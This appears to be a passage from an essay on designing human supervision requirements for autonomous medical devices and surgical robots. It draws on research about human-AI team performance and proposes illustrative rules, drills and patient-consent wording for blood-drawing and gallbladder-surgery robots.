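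But the patient still has to prove that a surgeon in the room would more likely than not have prevented the cut. The hospital's lawyers could cite the research on how often surgeons miss errors on a screen to argue that the surgeon's presence would have made no difference. If the court agreed, the claim over staffing would fail, leaving the patient with only the claim against the maker.

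## How to write a supervision requirement that works

A requirement to have a surgeon in the room is open to question if a hospital can plausibly argue that the surgeon would have changed nothing. Some medical devices already treat patients with no clinician watching, and for at least one of them, waiting for a clinician could be fatal.

### Devices that work without a clinician watching

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that adjusts the dose day and night. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Hespanhol, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems the standard of care in type 1 diabetes. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Fan, Deng and colleagues) pooled 65 randomised trials with 3,623 patients. Glucose stayed in the target range nearly three hours a day longer with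 the automated systems than with other insulin treatment. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were about equally common, though the trials can't rule out an increase of up to 31%.

An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and gives a shock to stop it. Experts estimate that mortality rises by 10% with every minute of a cardiac arrest, according to *Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators for the Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death*. A device that waited for a doctor's approval would therefore often wait too long. One wearable version sounds an alarm first, and a conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing buttons. This makes the patient the supervisor, which works because someone who can press the buttons probably doesn't need the shock.

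In laser eye surgery, a surgeon is present but reacts far too slowly to correct the aim. *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis* describes a machine that checks the eye's position in a new image before releasing a pulse, using an eye tracker that responds in as little as 2.5 milliseconds. A quick person needs a quarter of a second to press a button, and in that time a laser firing 500 pulses a second would fire about 125 more.

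These devices make mistakes. In one trial described in *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, about 15% of patients with a defibrillator received an inappropriate shock within five years. More recent patients seem to do better. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* found inappropriate shocks about a fifth as common as appropriate ones. But inappropriate shocks can be dangerous. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-year-old whose device mistook electrical noise for a lethal rhythm and delivered two needless shocks, which caused an actual lethal rhythm.

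Doctors made defibrillators safer by reprogramming them. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a study in which a longer detection period before treatment cut inappropriate shocks by 61%. In another, waiting about five seconds longer avoided 91% of treatments, because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Neither study reported any harm from the delay. A person watching the heart trace probably could not have achieved as much.

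The best reply is that each of these devices does a narrow job that engineers can specify almost completely. An insulin system adjusts a dose, and a laser follows a plan on a surface visible to its cameras. Defibrillators and eye lasers have also been used for decades, and insulin systems have been tested in dozens of randomised trials. Dissecting tissue around a bile duct is not a narrow job, and robots that do it don't have a long record.

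People also do more of the work than it seems. In 58 of the 65 insulin trials, the system still relied on the wearer to count carbohydrates or start mealtime doses. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that automated delivery raised the time in the target range from 48% to 64%. A commentary on the trial, summarised in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025), warns that the technology still requires attentiveness and problem solving. Doctors likewise supervise a defibrillator when they have time to think, by choosing beforehand when it should fire and looking at its recordings afterwards.

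### When a person makes the result worse

A supervisor can also make a machine's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a small difference of 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. In identifying fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the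 combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the agents.

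Clinical results are similar. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI gave better probability estimates than clinicians alone but worse ones than the AI alone. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis but is too unsure of it scores worse on this measure, so it may exaggerate the effect on patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

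Some doctors gain much more from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that assistance raised their accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. But the case for a supervisor depends on whether the doctor improves the machine's results, which a study showing that AI helps doctors may not test.

For soft-tissue surgery, the evidence currently favours having a supervisor. Nobody has shown that a robot can identify and cut the right structures in living patients better than a surgeon can, and combining a person with an AI tends to help when the person is the better of the two. If robots overtake surgeons, the same research will count against supervision. The research is only a rough guide either way, because in nearly all of the 2024 experiments a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is a very different task from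 watching a moving robot for a rare error. Still, a supervision requirement should specify what evidence would end it.

### Limits built into the robot

The easiest way to help a supervisor is to leave fewer errors for her to catch. A no-go zone does this by comparing the tool's position with a map and blocking any movement into a protected area. *Excimer laser 6th generation* describes a recent eye laser that sets a brief no-go zone around each treated spot so that the cornea can cool.

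In a comment published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University recommends using patient-specific models to keep surgical robots within protective boundaries. Such a model would have to track the bile duct as it moves each time someone pulls on the gallbladder. If the software misidentifies the ducts, the boundary will protect the wrong one.

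Speed limits also help if they allow for human reaction time. *Autonomous robotic alignment and dynamic illumination control of an ophthalmic slit lamp* describes an eye-imaging robot with a limit of 200 millimetres a second, though it never exceeded 50 in a session with a volunteer. Its lens works about 75 millimetres from the eye. At the limit, the robot could cover that distance in under 0.4 seconds, which wouldn't give a supervisor time to react, though the limit may be useful for other reasons.

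The robot should also be able to stop without leaving the patient in danger. This is simple for a laser, because withholding a pulse leaves the eye as it was. *Excimer Laser Surgery* describes trackers that block a pulse if the eye is out of position, and some systems switch the laser off if the eye's height changes by more than half a millimetre.

A surgical robot could come close to this if its makers divided the operation into short stretches, each ending in a stable state, such as "both clips closed, scissors withdrawn". If a sensor detected a problem partway through a stretch, the robot would finish or reverse the movement, whichever was safer, and then hold still. The surgeon would then take over with the patient stable rather than with a duct half cut. She would still need a button that stops the robot immediately, because the movement it is finishing may be the mistake.

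A robot that loses power can't finish what it is doing. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency shutdown after which the team continued with ordinary keyhole surgery. The team's hospital had identified 53 malfunctions in 678 robotic operations, or nearly 8%. Safe stops would make rushed takeovers less common, but hospitals would still need someone who could take over.

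### Approvals and alerts

A pause and an "approve" button before each irreversible step aren't enough, because surgeons in the still-frame experiment accepted about three in five wrong suggestions. A better requirement would have the surgeon mark the duct before seeing the robot's choice, and let the robot proceed only if the two choices match.

Suppose the surgeon and the robot each misidentify the duct in 2% of operations, for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong in only one operation in 2,500. The true rate would be higher, because scar tissue that misleads the software can also mislead the surgeon.

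A simpler arrangement would leave identification entirely to the surgeon and have the robot only clip and cut. There is modest support for this division. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The robot could also pause and call the surgeon when its software's confidence falls below a set level. A pause is harder to ignore than a confidence score on a screen, which doesn't seem to help much (Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024). But the robot will pause only for errors that lower its confidence, so a hospital should know what share of the robot's errors trigger alerts and how many alerts are false before relying on them.

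### Practising the takeover

Rehearsal has better evidence than most of these measures. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes how Zattoni and colleagues simulated an emergency switch from robotic to open prostate surgery 20 times. The time needed for the switch fell by 55.2%. Slower switches tended to involve more errors, and many errors happened because the tasks had no clear order. The staff improved partly by defining their roles and rearranging the room, which a surgeon practising alone couldn't have done.

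A checklist can also help. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, used operating-room recordings and the da Vinci Xi's service history to develop one for the system's most frequent faults. They tested it in a randomised trial in which 31 surgical trainees and senior surgeons had to resolve simulated robot errors with the checklist or by conventional methods. The checklist group resolved the third error in 43% less time, and reported lower workload on most measures and more confidence about handling malfunctions in real operations.

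The trial was small, and no patient was at risk. The 43% was its most striking result, so the average benefit was probably smaller. More importantly, the participants were dealing with malfunctions. A checklist for clearing a fault may help a surgeon after the robot stops, but it won't help her notice that a robot that is working properly is about to cut the wrong duct.

Some preparation takes little effort. AORN's *When the Robot Malfunctions*, advice from an American association of operating-room nurses, recommends opening and counting the basic instruments for open surgery before every robotic operation. The surgeon should also go over the contingency plan and remind staff of their roles before starting. The Newcastle team had not agreed when to give up on the robot, and could have done so during this briefing.

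*The second "time-out"* (Song, Vemana and colleagues, 2013) proposes a second safety pause partway through long operations, designed for problems such as injuries from the patient's position on the table. A surgeon who has watched a robot for two hours could use the same pause to state which clips are in place and what she would do next if the robot failed.

### Testing the supervisor and keeping records

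Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could test supervisors similarly, by planting errors among the robot's correct actions in a simulator. These tests might also keep supervisors more alert, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

A hospital needs to plant many errors to show that its supervisors catch errors reliably. If they catch 19 out of 20, their true rate could still be as low as 78%. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to give 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. A hospital could pool several surgeons' results to reach 59, though a good average might hide one surgeon who catches very few errors. Planting a false marking during a real operation, even one the robot can't act on, seems too risky until someone has shown that it doesn't confuse the surgeon.

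To record what happens outside the simulator, the robot should log every stop, refusal and takeover. A second clinician should then review the video and judge whether each one was necessary.

The hospital also needs access to the complete record, so that it can investigate an injury without depending on the manufacturer. The laser with the fast eye tracker gives surgeons a summary plot of the eye's position, but they need special software from the manufacturer to get the full data over time. The researchers who used the plot to study anxious patients didn't have those data.

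### An illustrative requirement for a blood-drawing robot

The numbers in this draft and the surgical one are examples. No regulator has adopted them, and a hospital would need to test them before using them. This draft keeps the FDA's limit of three robots but defines when a supervisor counts as available.

| Item | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Person | A phlebotomist who has drawn blood by hand at least 50 times in the past three months and has passed the test below |
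| Place | In the same room, with a clear view of every patient's face |
| Ratio | At most three robots, with no manual draws at the same time; a colleague takes patients whom the robot can't serve |
| Authority | May refuse to start a draw, stop any robot or take it out of use, without asking permission |
| Response time | Reaches a patient within 10 seconds of an alarm or call while a needle is in the arm; no new draw starts while the supervisor is helping someone |
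| Test | 20 unannounced drills a year in each department, including a colleague who pretends to faint and a deliberately swapped set of test tubes; staff must respond correctly in at least 19 |
| Record | Every alarm, stop, failed draw and injury, with the supervisor's arrival time and the number of robots running |
| Evidence for relaxing it | A randomised comparison of three and four robots per supervisor, with no meaningful increase in adverse events or response times |

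The rule against manual draws costs staff time, so a department that can't spare a colleague may have to run fewer robots.

The comparison in the last row is feasible. Suppose adverse events occur in 0.6% of draws, as in the Dutch trial. If the two ratios are equally safe, the hospital would need roughly 8,000 draws in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase to 0.9%. At 240 draws a day, each group would take about seven working weeks. The hospital would still learn little about rare nerve injuries from a trial this size, so it should keep recording them after it changes the ratio.

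### An illustrative requirement for an autonomous surgical step

This draft covers a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct by itself during gallbladder removal.

| Item | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Person | A surgeon who can finish the operation by keyhole or open surgery and has removed at least 20 gallbladders without the robot's autonomous functions in the past year |
| Place | Beside the patient, in sterile clothing, with instruments ready and a live view of the operation |
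| Ratio | One robot and one patient, with no other duties during the step |
| Authority | Marks the duct before seeing the robot's choice, approves each clip and cut, and may stop the robot or change to open surgery; neither the robot nor a manager may overrule a stop |
| Response time | The tool moves at no more than 1 millimetre a second near the ducts and must stop within 2 millimetres if the surgeon reacts within 1.5 seconds; in drills, she starts to control simulated bleeding within 30 seconds of a stop |
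| Test | At least 59 planted errors a year across the hospital's surgeons, and two rehearsed takeovers a year for each team; a missed error leads to retraining and a new test |
| Record | Video, both markings, the time taken over each approval, and every refusal, stop and takeover; a second surgeon reviews them monthly |
| Evidence for relaxing it | A large trial with and without the approval step, and proof that the robot identifies the duct better alone than with the surgeon |

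The requirement for 20 operations without the autonomous functions is meant to prevent deskilling. It also prevents the hospital from having the robot remove every gallbladder autonomously, even if the robot is faster.

Good results under supervision wouldn't justify removing the surgeon, because she may have been the reason for them. It would take about 3,000 operations without a bile duct injury to show with 95% confidence that even the robot and surgeon together have an injury rate below one in 1,000.

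Khosravi and Huo offer a partial solution. When people and AI work together, nobody sees how either would have done alone, so they propose rerunning a random sample of cases with only one of them. A hospital could do this with recorded video, since a surgeon can't cut the same duct twice. The software would identify the duct alone, and a different surgeon would identify it without seeing the software's answer. If the software alone were clearly more accurate than the surgeon and software together, that would be a reason to run a trial without the approval step. The surgeon should still stay in the room during that trial, because the result wouldn't show that the robot could deal with bleeding by itself.

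### What to tell the patient

*Robotic surgery risks vs rewards*, from the US government's AHRQ PSNet, describes a urologist who told a patient that robotic surgery was the best and safest way to remove his prostate, and that a surgeon would sit at a console in the operating room. This explanation makes it fairly clear who controls the instruments. With an autonomous robot, the patient also needs to know what the robot does by itself, what the supervisor does meanwhile, and what evidence there is that the robot is safe.

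For the gallbladder operation, a surgeon might say this, with the hospital's own figures in place of the invented ones:

"The robot will clip and cut one duct by itself. I'll choose the duct first, stay beside you, and approve each cut. I won't be looking after anyone else at that point. I might not be able to stop every mistake. If the robot fails, I'll finish by hand, possibly through a larger cut. That happened in four of our last 200 operations. You can have me do the whole operation myself, but the wait is three weeks longer."

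A hospital would be most tempted to remove the sentence saying that the supervising surgeon cannot stop every mistake. Without it, many patients would reasonably assume that a surgeon who is watching can prevent any injury. The patient should also hear who will explain what happened if something goes wrong, and whether the hospital will keep the video. This conversation should take place well before the day of surgery, while the patient can still easily choose the other option.

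A blood draw needs only a few sentences of explanation. Staff should tell the patient that one phlebotomist is looking after three machines, when to press the emergency button, and how long a person will take to arrive.

If the supervision arrangements change, the hospital has to ask for the patient's consent again. A patient who agreed to a surgeon at the bedside hasn't agreed to one who is covering two rooms because a colleague is ill. If the patient is already under anaesthetic when this happens, the surgeon should do the step by hand or wait until she can give it her full attention.
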